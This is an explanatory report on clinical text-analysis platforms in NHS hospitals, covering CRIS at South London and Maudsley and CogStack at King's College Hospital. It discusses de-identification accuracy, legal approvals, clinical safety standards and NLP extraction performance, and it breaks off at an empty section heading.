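# Clinical text-analysis platforms in NHS hospitals: data access, safety approval and the step from pilot to routine use

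## Free text in hospital records and the approvals an NHS platform needs

Clinical text-analysis platforms copy a hospital's notes, letters and reports into one searchable store and turn some of the text into coded data. Hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), the United Kingdom's public health system, have built them with partner universities since the late 2000s. The best known is CogStack, open-source software that began at King's College Hospital in London. Several other trusts, the NHS organisations that run one or more hospitals and are legally responsible for their records, have also adopted it. Staff have used the platforms to look for patients who might join a drug trial, or to find people with a heart-rhythm disorder who take the wrong blood thinner. Most of these uses started as pilots, which were time-limited trials with volunteer users and grant money, and many never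 got further. This was partly because of the quality of the software, and partly because of questions about who may look at patients' notes, who signs off a tool as safe, and who pays once the grant ends.

### Why clinicians keep typing

A hospital's main computer record, its electronic health record (EHR), holds both structured data and free text. Structured data are codes, numbers and choices from a list, such as a blood pressure or a diagnosis picked from a menu. Free text is whatever staff type in ordinary sentences. A database can count structured entries in seconds, but it cannot count the patients who fell at home last winter unless staff ticked a box for falls, even if several hundred letters mention a fall.

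Clinicians have decent reasons to type free text instead of filling in structured fields. Some of what they need to record, such as a patient's own account of the illness, has no field. Noor, Roguski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deployment of a Free-Text Analytics Platform at a UK National Health Service* that clinicians often skip the fields that do exist. Filling one in can be slow because the doctor has to search a dictionary of terms and choose among near-identical entries, whereas "T2DM" takes a second to type and colleagues know it means type 2 diabetes. Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues (2025) add in *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* that time spent on data entry can spoil the consultation.

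Structured diagnoses should be recorded in the problem list, which the Professional Record Standards Body's *Guidance for recording problems and diagnoses in electronic health records* defines as a list of a patient's problems sorted into active and inactive. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* describes fieldwork in which American researchers observed and interviewed 63 clinicians. The researchers heard that people stopped updating problem lists because they found them incomplete, which made the lists worse and discouraged others from using them.

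Poulos, Zhu and Shah (2021), in *Data gaps in electronic health record (EHR) systems*, measured how many diagnoses were missing from patients' problem lists at University College London Hospitals (UCLH), a large teaching trust, one year after it moved to Epic, a commercial EHR. They reviewed by hand the notes of 516 patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 from the first peak of the pandemic. The problem lists contained 2,841 diagnoses, and the review found another 1,722 that appeared only in the notes, so the lists held 62.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 60.8% to 63.7%). Adding the missing diagnoses would have raised the average from 5.51 to 8.84 per patient.

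The 62% figure comes from one trust, in an emergency, with a new computer system, so it is a poor guide to any other particular hospital. It may also make the lists look more complete than they are, because it leaves out diagnoses that nobody recorded. Still, the UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *COVID-19 Initiatives* page describes the result as comparable to findings elsewhere in Britain and abroad. It also reports the researchers' suspicion that staff got into the habit of typing diagnoses as free text when Epic arrived, and that the habit was then hard to change.

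Software that warns of drug interactions or reminds a team to monitor a chronic illness works from coded entries, so it cannot react to a condition recorded only in a letter. Jiang-Kells and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which clinicians with structured problem lists made better decisions more quickly. A researcher who searched only the UCLH problem lists would have missed more than a third of the diagnoses.

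Some missing diagnoses can be found without analysing text. The American group wrote rules to infer them from other structured data and alert the clinician. For example, a high blood-sugar reading plus the drug metformin implies diabetes. In the group's earlier single-site trial, additions to the problem list rose by 300% for the 17 conditions the rules covered. This method works only for conditions that show up in lab results, prescriptions or bills.

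The larger figure that writers on this subject usually open with, that 80% of health data are unstructured, deserves little weight. Noor and colleagues offer it as an estimate and cite a 2015 article in HIT Consultant, a trade news site. The same figure was already circulating in business writing about company data of every sort in the late 1990s, with no clear origin. It also combines scans with letters, and it is hard to tell whether it counts files, bytes or facts. The UCLH audit measured something narrower that a doctor would recognise.

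### From a sentence to a code

Natural language processing (NLP) is software that analyses human language, and the task that matters most in hospitals is concept extraction: finding a mention in text and linking it to the right entry in a medical dictionary. In the NHS that dictionary is normally SNOMED CT, which gives each clinical idea its own number. Take an invented line from an admission note:

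*67M, known AF, on apixaban. No fever. Mother had breast cancer.*

MedCAT, the extraction software inside CogStack, first finds the strings in such a line that match a name or synonym in the dictionary: "AF", "apixaban", "fever" and "breast cancer". "AF" is ambiguous, because in a maternity note it may mean amniotic fluid. During training, MedCAT learned a numerical representation of the words that tend to surround each concept. Here "apixaban", a blood thinner, appears nearby, so atrial fibrillation (SNOMED CT number 49436004) is the more likely match. Clinicians then improve the matching by correcting MedCAT's output on several hundred documents (500 to 600, according to Noor and colleagues).

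A second set of small models then uses the surrounding words to label each matched mention as affirmed, denied or suspected, as current or past, and as about the patient or someone else. In the example line, the models label "fever" as denied. The system that Jiang-Kells and colleagues built on MedCAT then uses a lookup table to replace denied fever with the SNOMED CT concept "apyrexia", the absence of fever, and discards denied findings that have no counterpart in the table. It also discards the mother's cancer. Without this labelling, the system would wrongly record that the patient has fever and breast cancer.

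Precision and recall measure how well text-analysis software performs. Suppose a batch of letters contains 40 genuine mentions of atrial fibrillation, and the software reports 36, of which 30 are right. Its precision is 30 out of 36 (83%), the share of its reports that are right. Its recall is 30 out of 40 (75%), the share of genuine mentions it finds.

- Precision is the share of its findings that are correct: 30 / 36, or 83%.
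- Recall is the share of the true items that it finds: 30 / 40, or 75%.

Here the software has raised six false alarms and missed ten cases. Making it more cautious usually reduces false alarms but increases misses. Which kind of error matters more depends on the job. A nurse who screens trial candidates by hand can tolerate false alarms, but if a tool that proposes entries for a patient's record produces many of them, doctors will stop looking at it.

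De-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details from notes, depends on recall, the share of those details that the software finds. Noor and colleagues report that Philter, the open-source tool on which UCLH based its own module, exceeded 99% recall on a standard test set. Even at that high rate, a batch of notes containing 10,000 names, addresses and numbers could still have nearly 100 of them left legible. This is the main reason trusts restrict access to de-identified text when they might release a de-identified table.

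Structured data also need checking for accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in UK Hospital Medicine* (Carroll, Boodhoo and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis that used standard diagnosis codes to identify hospital admissions for heart failure, with a precision of 36.4% at best when checked against expert review. Comparisons between text extraction and coded data should therefore take the codes' errors into account rather than assuming the codes are correct.

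### Permission to use the notes

A project that uses free text from hospital records must comply with both data protection law and the common law duty of confidentiality. Data protection law, chiefly the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, which Parliament amended in 2025, governs all handling of information about identifiable people. The duty of confidentiality binds anyone a patient has spoken to in confidence, and a lawful basis under data protection law does not remove it.

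The approvals a project needs depend mostly on its purpose. For example, a search for everyone with atrial fibrillation who is not on a blood thinner is direct care if the patients' own team runs it to call them in. The team can then rely on what patients already expect of the people treating them. The same search is service evaluation if a trust runs it to see how well its clinics perform, and research if a university runs it to produce findings that apply beyond that hospital. Any use other than the patient's own care is a secondary use and needs more approvals.

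Jackson, Kartoglu and colleagues (2018), in *CogStack*, sorted the possibilities at King's into four routes:

- Named departments, such as the clinical coders who translate each stay into codes for payment, may use identifiable records for a few defined purposes.
- Trust staff may study pseudonymised records (a code replaces each identity) in limited amounts to improve services, if the Caldicott Guardian approves and the patients stand to benefit.
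- Outside researchers may work on de-identified records inside a secure environment, with research ethics approval.
- Researchers may ask each patient for consent, which permits the most and reaches the fewest people.

Jackson and colleagues were describing the 1998 Data Protection Act, which has since gone, but sorting by purpose remains the right way to start.

The Caldicott Guardian is usually the first person a project has to convince. Every trust has one, normally a senior clinician, who protects the confidentiality of patient information. The title comes from Fiona Caldicott, who led a review of the subject in 1997. Guardians want to know whether a purpose needs confidential information at all and, if so, what the least amount would be. Free text makes that amount hard to limit. An analyst can be given only the columns needed from a table, but letters about knee surgery include whatever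 else the surgeon wrote, which may cover the patient's drinking or divorce.

The next requirement is a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written account of a project's privacy risks and how the project will address them. The UK GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, which includes large-scale use of health records. A single assessment for the platform is seldom enough. At UCLH, Noor and colleagues explain, researchers apply through an internal system, complete the appropriate DPIAs and wait for the trust's information governance lead to approve each one before they can access the data or use models trained on it. The time this takes depends partly on the trust's own procedures. At the peaks of the pandemic, UCLH cut the application for COVID-19 work to a one-page form, and a committee met twice a week to handle requests.

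Most research needs review by a research ethics committee, but service evaluation does not. This tempts teams to call their work evaluation, and the distinction is unclear even to those trying to apply it honestly. In September 2026 the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, asked for greater clarity about when AI-related activities count as research (*HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026). Research on records in bulk usually takes place in a secure environment, because asking every patient for consent is impractical. Carroll and colleagues describe the standard arrangement, in which researchers see pseudonymised records without individual consent but with ethical approval.

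Some projects cannot work that way, because people outside the care team must see text that still identifies patients. A typical case is a university employee labelling raw letters to train a model. For such projects, section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, together with regulations from 2002, allows the duty of confidentiality to be set aside for a specified medical purpose when seeking consent is impracticable and anonymised data will not do. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, an independent panel, examines applications and advises the Health Research Authority on research and the Secretary of State for Health on everything else. Many text platforms are designed to avoid the need for section 251 support by running the software on hospital servers, keeping raw text in the hands of trust staff, and letting researchers see only the de-identified output.

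Since 2018, patients in England have been able to use the national data opt-out to stop their confidential information being used for research and planning. In practice, it has the greatest effect on projects that rely on section 251. Before such a project receives any data, the trust checks its patients against the national list and removes the whole record of anyone who has opted out. The opt-out does not apply to direct care, studies to which the patient has agreed, or data that are truly anonymous. It may apply to de-identified free text, which careful trusts hesitate to treat as truly anonymous because of the recall figures above.

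### Signing off safety

Two separate NHS standards cover the risk that the software might harm someone. DCB0129 applies to whoever makes a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses it. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the maker assesses the product and hands over the documents, and the hospital then assesses it again for the way it plans to configure and use it. A trust that writes its own software must do both assessments.

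Each side appoints a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists every way the product might contribute to harm, the possible effect on a patient, the controls, and the remaining risk. For example, a tool that extracts allergies might miss "rash with penicillin" and leave the allergy list empty, and a doctor who trusts the list might then prescribe penicillin. To reduce this risk, the team might require clinicians to confirm the list themselves and display a warning that an empty result does not mean the patient has no allergies. The clinical safety case is the argument that the system is safe enough to release, supported by the log and test results. The makers of MiADE, UCLH's tool for suggesting diagnoses while a doctor writes, followed this process.

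Under DCB0160, the obligation to manage a system's clinical risk covers its deployment, use, maintenance and decommissioning (NHS England, *Clinical Risk Management*, 2018).

NHS bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which in law means taking them seriously and having a good reason to depart from them. This wording, from NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, is more exact than the NHS England explainer, which calls compliance mandatory. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying powers. The general duty towards such standards became a duty to comply in July 2025, and since February 2026 it can extend to IT suppliers. But the current versions, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, date from 2018, and the older, weaker duty still applies to them until NHS England issues new ones.

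NHS England is reviewing its digital clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. In 2025 it held eleven focus groups. Participants supported mandatory standards but thought that compliance checks were too weak and that the standards barely covered AI or monitoring after launch. A public consultation then ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England intends to publish a response and a proposed approach before revising the standards, and no revised text seems to have appeared by early December.

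Buyers also use a checklist. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability with accessibility. A new form with a quarter fewer questions came out in February 2026 and replaced the old one that April. Three of its rules bear directly on home-grown platforms:

- A product on trial needs the assessment just as a purchased one does.
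- Software that a trust builds for itself must meet the same requirements, though the trust can check them during the build and skip a separate assessment at the end.
- Once the trust offers that software to another organisation, even free of charge, it becomes a manufacturer and has to keep the paperwork up to date.

Under that last rule, a team that shares its code with a neighbouring hospital takes on a supplier's duties, though it probably doesn't have a supplier's staff.

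Software may also be a medical device. Carroll and colleagues explain that, under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, AI intended to diagnose, monitor or treat a medical condition counts as one and needs a UKCA mark or its European equivalent, the CE mark. Makers of low-risk products can certify themselves, while high-risk products face rigorous assessment. Because classification depends on what the product is for, the same extraction engine may be a medical device in one use and not in another. A search box over old letters is probably not a device. A rule that tells a doctor which patients need a blood thinner is hard to describe as anything other than an aid to treatment. A tool that offers a code for a diagnosis the doctor has just typed could be argued either way.

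These rules are also changing. In May 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's device regulator, published draft amending regulations for comment (MHRA, 2026). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, which expected adoption in late 2026, the draft changes how regulators classify devices. A team that classifies its software now may therefore have to do so again. On 10 September the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) issued its recommendations, to which the government has yet to respond. They include continuous real-world monitoring of AI devices, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*.

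A retrospective research project has more difficulty justifying access to patient notes than a bedside tool does, but it faces few or no clinical safety requirements because nobody treats a patient on the basis of its results. A bedside tool has to meet those requirements in full. A research project that wants to become a bedside service therefore cannot simply reuse its existing approvals. It has to start on a set of documents that its researchers have never had to write, often at about the time their grant runs out.

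### What makes a service routine

Approval allows a tool to be used, but many approved tools have no users. Five conditions distinguish a routine service from a long pilot.

Once a platform is routine, ordinary staff use it because it is how the work gets done. Enthusiasts who helped design a tool will tolerate many of its faults, so their usage figures are weak evidence of whether a registrar on a night shift would use it.

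A service in routine use is paid for from a running budget. A service funded by research grants is still a pilot, even if it is on its third consecutive grant and many people depend on it.

A named person or team is responsible for the platform and must fix the overnight feed if it fails, even on a bank holiday. When that person leaves, the duty passes to a successor. University staff on fixed-term contracts can rarely promise this.

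Carroll and colleagues make monitoring the last of their six stages of adoption, after implementation. Text tools need it more than most because the language of clinical notes changes over time. For example, the notes used to train a model in 2019 did not contain the word "COVID".

A tool in routine use also keeps working when the hospital changes its record system. A text platform draws on the databases of the hospital's EHR, and a new supplier brings a new layout. Noor and colleagues report that the earlier version of CogStack needed custom scripts to bring in data from live and older systems, and that these became a burden as the number of data flows grew. UCLH's move to Epic in 2019 left some 16 million archived records to be brought in alongside the new ones. Hospitals change their main system perhaps once in a decade or two, so for many tools nobody yet knows whether they would keep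 working after a change.

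## South London and Maudsley: research access to de-identified psychiatric notes

South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust provides specialist mental health care for four London boroughs with about 1.3 million residents. Psychiatric records are mostly narrative because blood tests can't detect symptoms such as hearing voices, so clinicians record what patients tell them and how they interpret it. The trust has kept these notes entirely on computer since 2006. In 2007 it began working with King's College London to build a de-identified copy that researchers could search, called Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS).

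Psychiatrists had long kept case registers, which are lists of everyone treated for mental illness in an area. Stewart, Soremekun and colleagues (2009) recount in *The South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust Biomedical Research Centre* that many closed in the 1980s because staff maintained them by hand and clinicians had to fill in extra forms. CRIS copies the ordinary record, so it needs no extra forms. A researcher enters a diagnosis, a date range or a phrase, chooses which fields to see, and gets a spreadsheet. The register held 122,440 people in October 2008. It now holds over 500,000, according to *Smoking and obsessive–compulsive symptoms in patients with schizophrenia* (2026).

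The founders worked to a rule they called "consent or anonymise". They argued that English case law allowed a hospital to put records to a new use without asking patients, provided the data were anonymous. Seeking consent from everyone would probably have skewed the sample. *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register* (Fernandes, Cloete and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of some 16,000 patients in Minnesota in which refusals were most common among people seen for mental health reasons. The project therefore depended on how well software could hide identities in free text.

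### Masking the notes

CRIS builds a separate dictionary of identifiers for each patient. It collects the names, aliases, addresses, phone numbers and birth date that staff have entered in the patient's record, along with the details of relatives and other contacts. It then generates variants, so a birth date of 20/08/1987 also produces "20.8.87" and "20th Aug 1987". The software replaces any of these strings in that patient's notes with ZZZZZ, or with QQQQQ for a relative.

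The method does not require software to recognise names, but it can mask ordinary words. If the patient is called Mark, "9 mark out of 30" becomes "9 ZZZZZ out of 30". The more serious weakness is that it relies on staff having entered identifiers in the dictionary and spelled them correctly, so "Marik" and unrecorded nicknames stay visible. Staff names stay visible by design. In the structured fields, researchers see only the month and year of birth, and a small census area instead of a postcode.

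Fernandes and colleagues checked 500 notes by hand against the originals. The software had masked 3,573 identifiers and left 89 visible, a recall of 97.6%, with a reported precision of 98.8%. Misspellings accounted for 63 of the misses, and the other 26 were details missing from the source fields. A second test covered first and last names only, in just 20 notes. CRIS masked 169 of the 191 names, or 88.5%. A machine-learning tool called MIST masked 78.1%, but the team had trained it on only 50 notes.

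A stray first name seldom identifies anyone, so the trust's committees defined a potential breach as three or more identifiers, correct or recognisably misspelt, in one patient's notes. One note in the 500 met that definition. The team also read about 20 successive notes for each of 50 patients and found no breach. However, one man's notes contained a prison phone number, his prison reference number and a misspelt version of his surname. Fernandes and colleagues rated the risk as low because a researcher could not confirm the details. That rating seems too low, since these details could help a determined reader identify him. Masking also cannot disguise events that newspapers have reported.

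### Who may search, and how the trust checks them

Because de-identification misses some identifiers, the trust relies at least as much on controlling who can read the notes. A working group chaired by a mental health service user wrote the access procedures. Its members included the Caldicott Guardian, the trust's child protection lead and a former chair of a research ethics committee.

The trust's Caldicott Committee signed off the technical design of the CRIS database in November 2007. An independent research ethics committee in Oxfordshire approved CRIS as a database for secondary analysis in September 2008, and the trust's executive approved it in October. The ethics approval covers later studies of the de-identified records, so researchers apply to the trust for each project rather than to an ethics committee. The approval lasts five years at a time, and NIHR Maudsley BRC, the research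 centre that runs CRIS for the trust and the university, obtained the latest renewal in September 2023.

Each project then goes to the CRIS Oversight Committee, which a patient or carer chairs. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS) Operational Security model* (2024) sets out the current rules. Every project needs the approval of a patient representative and the trust's information governance lead, and members step aside from projects in which they have a research interest. The committee asks whether the work could benefit patients, who supervises it, and whether anyone might recognise a patient. Projects need extra safeguards if they involve groups of fewer than ten people or cases known to the public, or if the researchers want to read the notes themselves. The committee refuses requests to monitor the performance of individual staff. Approval takes about four weeks,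 according to NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Welcome to CRIS* (2025).

Every named user needs current data protection training and either a contract with the trust, which may be honorary, or a research passport. These requirements bind university staff to the trust's confidentiality policies. Users work inside the trust's network and may not copy data to a memory stick, even an encrypted one. Normally only aggregate results leave the network, and the Caldicott and oversight committees must agree to any exception for individual patient records.

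CRIS logs each search with the user's name, the time, the search terms, the fields returned and the place where any export was saved. Staff compare the log with what the committee approved, and in 2013 they did this weekly for every project. Only the CRIS administrator can see the log. The administrator can also delete parts of it, but the system records the deletion.

Patients can opt out. *Cohort profile of the South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust* (Perera, Broadbent and colleagues, 2016) reports that three had done so by early 2016, when the register held more than 250,000 records. This is weak evidence of near-unanimous consent. The trust publishes leaflets, holds drop-in sessions and keeps a public register of projects, but most people who see a psychiatrist in a crisis are unlikely to remember a leaflet about a research database. Amelia Jewell, who leads on research governance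 at the trust, acknowledged in IJPDS's *Building transparency into the data journey of mental health case records* that harder-to-reach groups have been a challenge.

Since April 2021, the national opt-out has applied to uses of CRIS that rely on section 251 support. These are mostly linkages, in which a separate trust team matches CRIS patients to hospital admissions, deaths, cancer registrations or school records. Matching needs NHS numbers or names, so masking alone cannot make it lawful. Researchers may not study the characteristics of people who have opted out. This is fair to those people, but it prevents anyone from measuring how their absence biases the results.

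### What informed citizens accepted

Patients may not accept access to their records even when it is lawful. Ford, Oswald and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* with a citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear expert witnesses and deliberate before voting. They chose 18 people from around Brighton out of 227 applicants, roughly matching England's mix of age, sex, ethnicity, education and opinions on sharing medical records.

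The jury sat for three days. Jurors tried anonymising a health record, then questioned witnesses who included a clinician, a computer scientist, a bioethicist and a barrister. One speaker argued for sharing free text and another for caution. The jurors then voted anonymously on a scenario about an invented patient, Tom, who has diabetes and later hears voices. In the scenario, a university has asked his GP practice and mental health trust for records of patients like him.

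| Data requested | Yes | Only if patients can opt out | Only if patients opt in | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded data on diabetes | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Free text on diabetes | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Free text on mental health | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

No juror refused outright, but four who would have released coded data without conditions wanted an opt-out before releasing text. More surprisingly, given the Minnesota refusals, no juror treated psychiatric notes differently from notes about diabetes. Overall, six jurors were strongly supportive of using free text in health research and twelve were fairly supportive. They most favoured a method in which people code some anonymised notes and researchers use these to train software to code the rest. Ten jurors supported it strongly and eight fairly.

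The jurors also suggested that patients be told at the outset who would use their text and why, that patients take part in ethics decisions, and that researchers keep improving the masking. Ford and colleagues point out that they never asked which of these suggestions the jurors would insist on, so the opt-out is the only condition that the votes establish.

A jury of eighteen people from one area cannot settle national policy, and three of the jurors thought the information had favoured using free text. When the jurors answered the recruitment question on sharing records again at the end, seven had become more willing and five less. The witnesses did not cover commercial use or linkage between databases, so the jury's votes do not directly support CRIS's linkages. CRIS already does much of what the jury suggested, and it is stricter than the release in Tom's case because the text stays inside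 the trust.

*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) describes a second study, in which members of the public discussed how to govern clinical free text. It reports no votes, but the participants also wanted openness, along with consistent standards and language across organisations.

### From sentences to variables

At first, researchers had to read the notes to collect data from them. One doctoral project collected some 11,000 scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, from 2,860 records. The NLP application that replaced this work had extracted 107,384 scores from 24,705 patients by June 2014.

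Perera and colleagues describe two ways the team built its applications. For some, language engineers wrote rules by hand with GATE, a text-analysis toolkit from the University of Sheffield, and revised them as clinicians corrected the output. For others, a clinician marked whether each sentence recorded a symptom, recorded its absence or was irrelevant, and a machine-learning program learned which words went with which label. The team favoured precision over recall. Its smoking application was right about 93% of the smokers it reported but found only 58% of those in the test set. The team reasoned that notes over several years usually repeat a fact, giving the software several chances to catch it. This works well for smoking but less well for something recorded only once.

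NIHR Maudsley BRC's *CRIS NLP Applications Library* now lists over 80 applications, most of which run monthly. The aggression application counts phrases such as "reported to be quite aggressive towards" but excludes phrases such as "aggression won't be tolerated". On 100 documents, it had a precision of 91% and a recall of 75%. The application for concrete thinking, a difficulty with abstract ideas, has to exclude references to concrete floors and plans, and has a recall of 41%.

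Two other entries show what users should check before relying on such data. The apathy application is correct for 93% of individual mentions but only 73% of patients when tested on people with depression, and most studies count patients. For executive function, the ability to plan and control one's actions, agreement between two human readers was only 40%, on a scale where zero is chance and 100% is perfect, and software cannot do much better than the people who label its examples. The July 2026 version of the catalogue, NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Library of production-ready applications* (2026), adds applications for gait, thyroid hormone and a set of 21 long-term physical conditions. The last of these was built with MedCAT, the engine inside CogStack.

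Much of the published research concerns early death. One study, summarised by Perera and colleagues, put life expectancy at birth for people with personality disorder 17 to 19 years below that of the general population in England and Wales. Another used the notes to study clozapine, an antipsychotic usually reserved for schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs. An application identified patients currently taking it, with a precision of 96% on 279 documents and a recall of 92% on 200. Patients on clozapine had markedly lower mortality, which differences in service use and a range of other factors did not explain. Extraction errors on this scale are unlikely to have produced the result, since putting a few patients in the wrong group normally shrinks a difference. Doctors' choice of who gets clozapine is a greater concern, because no adjustment can fully remove its effect.

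The number of papers based on CRIS has continued to grow, to more than 400 by the count in *The association between older adult abuse and emergency department attendance* (2026). That study used NLP to find recorded abuse and linked the patients to national hospital data. *Dementia-related volumetric assessments in neuroradiology reports* (2025) covered 4,007 brain-scan reports for patients referred from memory clinics. *Ascertaining antidepressant treatment episodes from specialist mental healthcare record text fields* describes an algorithm that turns scattered mentions of a drug into periods of treatment, which its developers applied to depression that is difficult to treat. The trust has also approved a study of how often notes mention AI chatbots. The researchers will also look for links between chatbot use and worsening psychosis, according to the trust's *Use of artificial intelligence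 chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*.

### A permanent research service and a separate route to care

As a service to researchers, CRIS meets most of the tests of routine use. It has run since 2008 with named teams for data extraction, linkage, NLP and technical support. When the trust rebuilt the software, it repeated the masking evaluation, and in May 2018 the oversight committee accepted that the new version did as well as the old. CRIS has not yet been through a replacement of the trust's main record system. Its funding is less secure, because it grew out of awards from the National Institute for Health Research, the government's funder of health research, and is still based in a centre that depends on them.

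Results reach the patients in the register much less directly. Staff may use CRIS for audit, service evaluation and, since 2021, quality improvement, but not for managing services. A researcher who notices that a group of patients is missing a physical health check sees only code numbers, which only the CRIS administrator and technical staff can link to people. For an audit or evaluation, the administrator needs approval from both the oversight committee and the Caldicott Guardian's side of the trust to do so.

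Inviting patients to join a study required new permissions. Under a scheme that four bodies approved in 2010 and 2011, a member of the patient's clinical team asks the patient whether researchers may contact them about future studies. A recruiter searches the de-identified records and sends the administrator a list of codes. CRIS then releases NHS numbers only for patients who agreed to be contacted, and the recruiter checks with each patient's care co-ordinator before contacting them.

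A clinician using a tool for treatment must know whose record it is and have current data, neither of which CRIS provides. Such a tool comes under direct care, so the research ethics approval does not cover it. Unlike a research database, it also needs a clinical safety case.

The trust therefore has a separate Clinical Informatics Service. It runs NLP on patients' records and shows clinicians the results as charts and maps, for individuals and for groups, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Information for patients and the public*. That page does not include the number of clinicians who use the service or any measure of its effect on patients. The trust has also used CogStack in medication reviews.

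Research findings can also reach care through a published model, and this is slow for different reasons. *Transdiagnostic Individualized Clinically Based Risk Calculator* (2019) refined a tool, built on CRIS data, that estimates a patient's risk of developing psychosis. Another trust, on the south-east coast of England, later had to test the tool on its own patients. *Local adaptation and validation of a transdiagnostic risk calculator* (2025) explains that psychosis is less common there than in London and that the trust runs no substance-use services. Its researchers could test the tool using routine notes because the trust pays a company, Akrivia Health, to run a version of CRIS.

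## King's College Hospital: the first CogStack deployment

King's College Hospital is a general teaching hospital that neighbours South London and Maudsley on Denmark Hill. Several people who had worked on CRIS also helped to build the King's text platform. King's needed to identify particular patients by name, which CRIS prevents by design, so that it could invite them to join a study while they were still coming to its clinics.

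King's College Hospital was one of the recruiting centres for the 100,000 Genomes Project, a national programme to read the complete DNA of people with cancers or rare diseases. Jackson and colleagues report that the hospital struggled to identify patients who met the project's criteria and to write a detailed description of each recruit's signs and symptoms. The information needed was spread across many systems, because departments such as imaging and intensive care ran their own software, and staff could not search all of it in one place. NHS England funded a cheaper alternative to the commercial search products then on sale, and this became CogStack.

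### How a letter reaches the search screen

CogStack checks the hospital's databases at intervals for anything new or changed since its last run, such as a letter that a clinic typed in Word, printed, signed and scanned back in as a PDF. It splits each batch (10,000 rows, say) into smaller pieces for several machines to process, and starts the next batch only when every piece is done. According to Bean's undated slides, *The CogStack platform*, CogStack's data store at King's ran 15 minutes behind the live record.

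CogStack then extracts the text from each file. Apache Tika, an open-source program, reads Word documents, spreadsheets and ordinary PDFs. The scanned letter is only a picture, so another open-source program, Tesseract, uses optical character recognition (OCR) to identify the characters by their shapes. Tika could not yet pass scanned PDFs to Tesseract, so the team wrote code to connect the two.

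Next, CogStack attaches some facts from the structured record, such as the patient's age on the date of the letter, the first half of the postcode and laboratory results. If the copy is for secondary use, it also masks the patient's name, address and other identifiers.

The original version relied on two outside tools to extract concepts. Bio-YODIE matched phrases to the Unified Medical Language System, an American collection of medical vocabularies. Bio-LarK matched them to the Human Phenotype Ontology, the catalogue of signs and symptoms that the Genomes Project used. Both were weaker than their best figures suggest. On 201 psychiatric documents from South London and Maudsley, Bio-YODIE chose the right dictionary entry 92.6% of the time when it was given the location of each mention. When it had to find the mentions and identify their types itself, its F1 score, which balances precision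 and recall, was 0.523 out of 1. Bio-LarK scored 0.95, but on published research abstracts. In 2018 nobody had yet tested either tool on King's own notes, so the concept search was closer to a demonstration, while word search was dependable.

Finally, CogStack loads the text, the attached facts and the extracted concepts into Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine. Elasticsearch does not need columns defined in advance, which saves a lot of work in a hospital where every source has a different layout. Staff search through Kibana, a web page that works much like the search box of an online shop and highlights the matching words.

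By December 2016 the platform held four main indexes, which are separately searchable collections:

| Index | What it holds | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic observations | Test results and short notes | 248,028,823 |
| Orders | Prescribing information | 66,838,164 |
| Observations | Clinical notes from consultations | 24,991,406 |
| Documents | Letters and other files | 8,736,295 |

Jackson and colleagues give the total as approximately 300 million records, though the rows in their table add up to nearly 349 million. About a tenth are clinical notes and documents. The records covered about 2.9 million patients from 2004 to 2016. Just over half of the patients had no ethnicity recorded, which limits any check on whether the tools work equally well across ethnic groups. The store had no GP records.

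Learning how the hospital's systems fitted together took more of the team's time than any other part of the deployment. Some systems were unavailable at certain hours and others could handle only a limited number of requests before they slowed down the wards, so the team had to adjust its plans as it went.

### Two copies for four purposes

King's kept both an identifiable and a de-identified copy of its records because the four routes to access that Jackson and colleagues set out require different levels of masking. Clinical coders and the staff who report cancer survival figures to the government need real identities, so the team switched masking off for them. Service improvement projects, such as an attempt to change how wards predict length of stay, use pseudonymised records. Outside researchers work in a closed environment and need text that the software has also masked.

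Recruitment for the Genomes Project did not fit neatly into any of the four routes. Patients consented when they joined, but somebody had to search their records before anyone could invite them. Project staff therefore worked with the clinical teams, who checked likely candidates and approached them during their normal care.

Keeping two copies helps only if the software controls who can open each one. Staff signed in with their hospital accounts, a system manager granted access to each index separately, and the software logged what staff did. The manager could also restrict access to particular documents or fields.

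The closed research environment took longer. Bean's slides list its CRIS-style governance model as still under review. The environment became the King's Electronic Records Research Interface (KERRI), which runs under an ethics application from 2018. Its committee includes clinicians, patient representatives and the Caldicott Guardian. HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, lists one KERRI dataset in its catalogue. A King's employee or affiliate must lead any study that uses it. A new ethics approval followed in February 2024. According to the Health Research Authority's *Health Data Research of Kings College Hospital health records 2023*, a lay person chairs the committee, patients or their carers can opt out, and local clinical and academic groups have promised two years of seed funding. Because this funding is time-limited, the research side is less secure than the underlying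 platform by the tests of routine use.

### Masking addresses that somebody has mistyped

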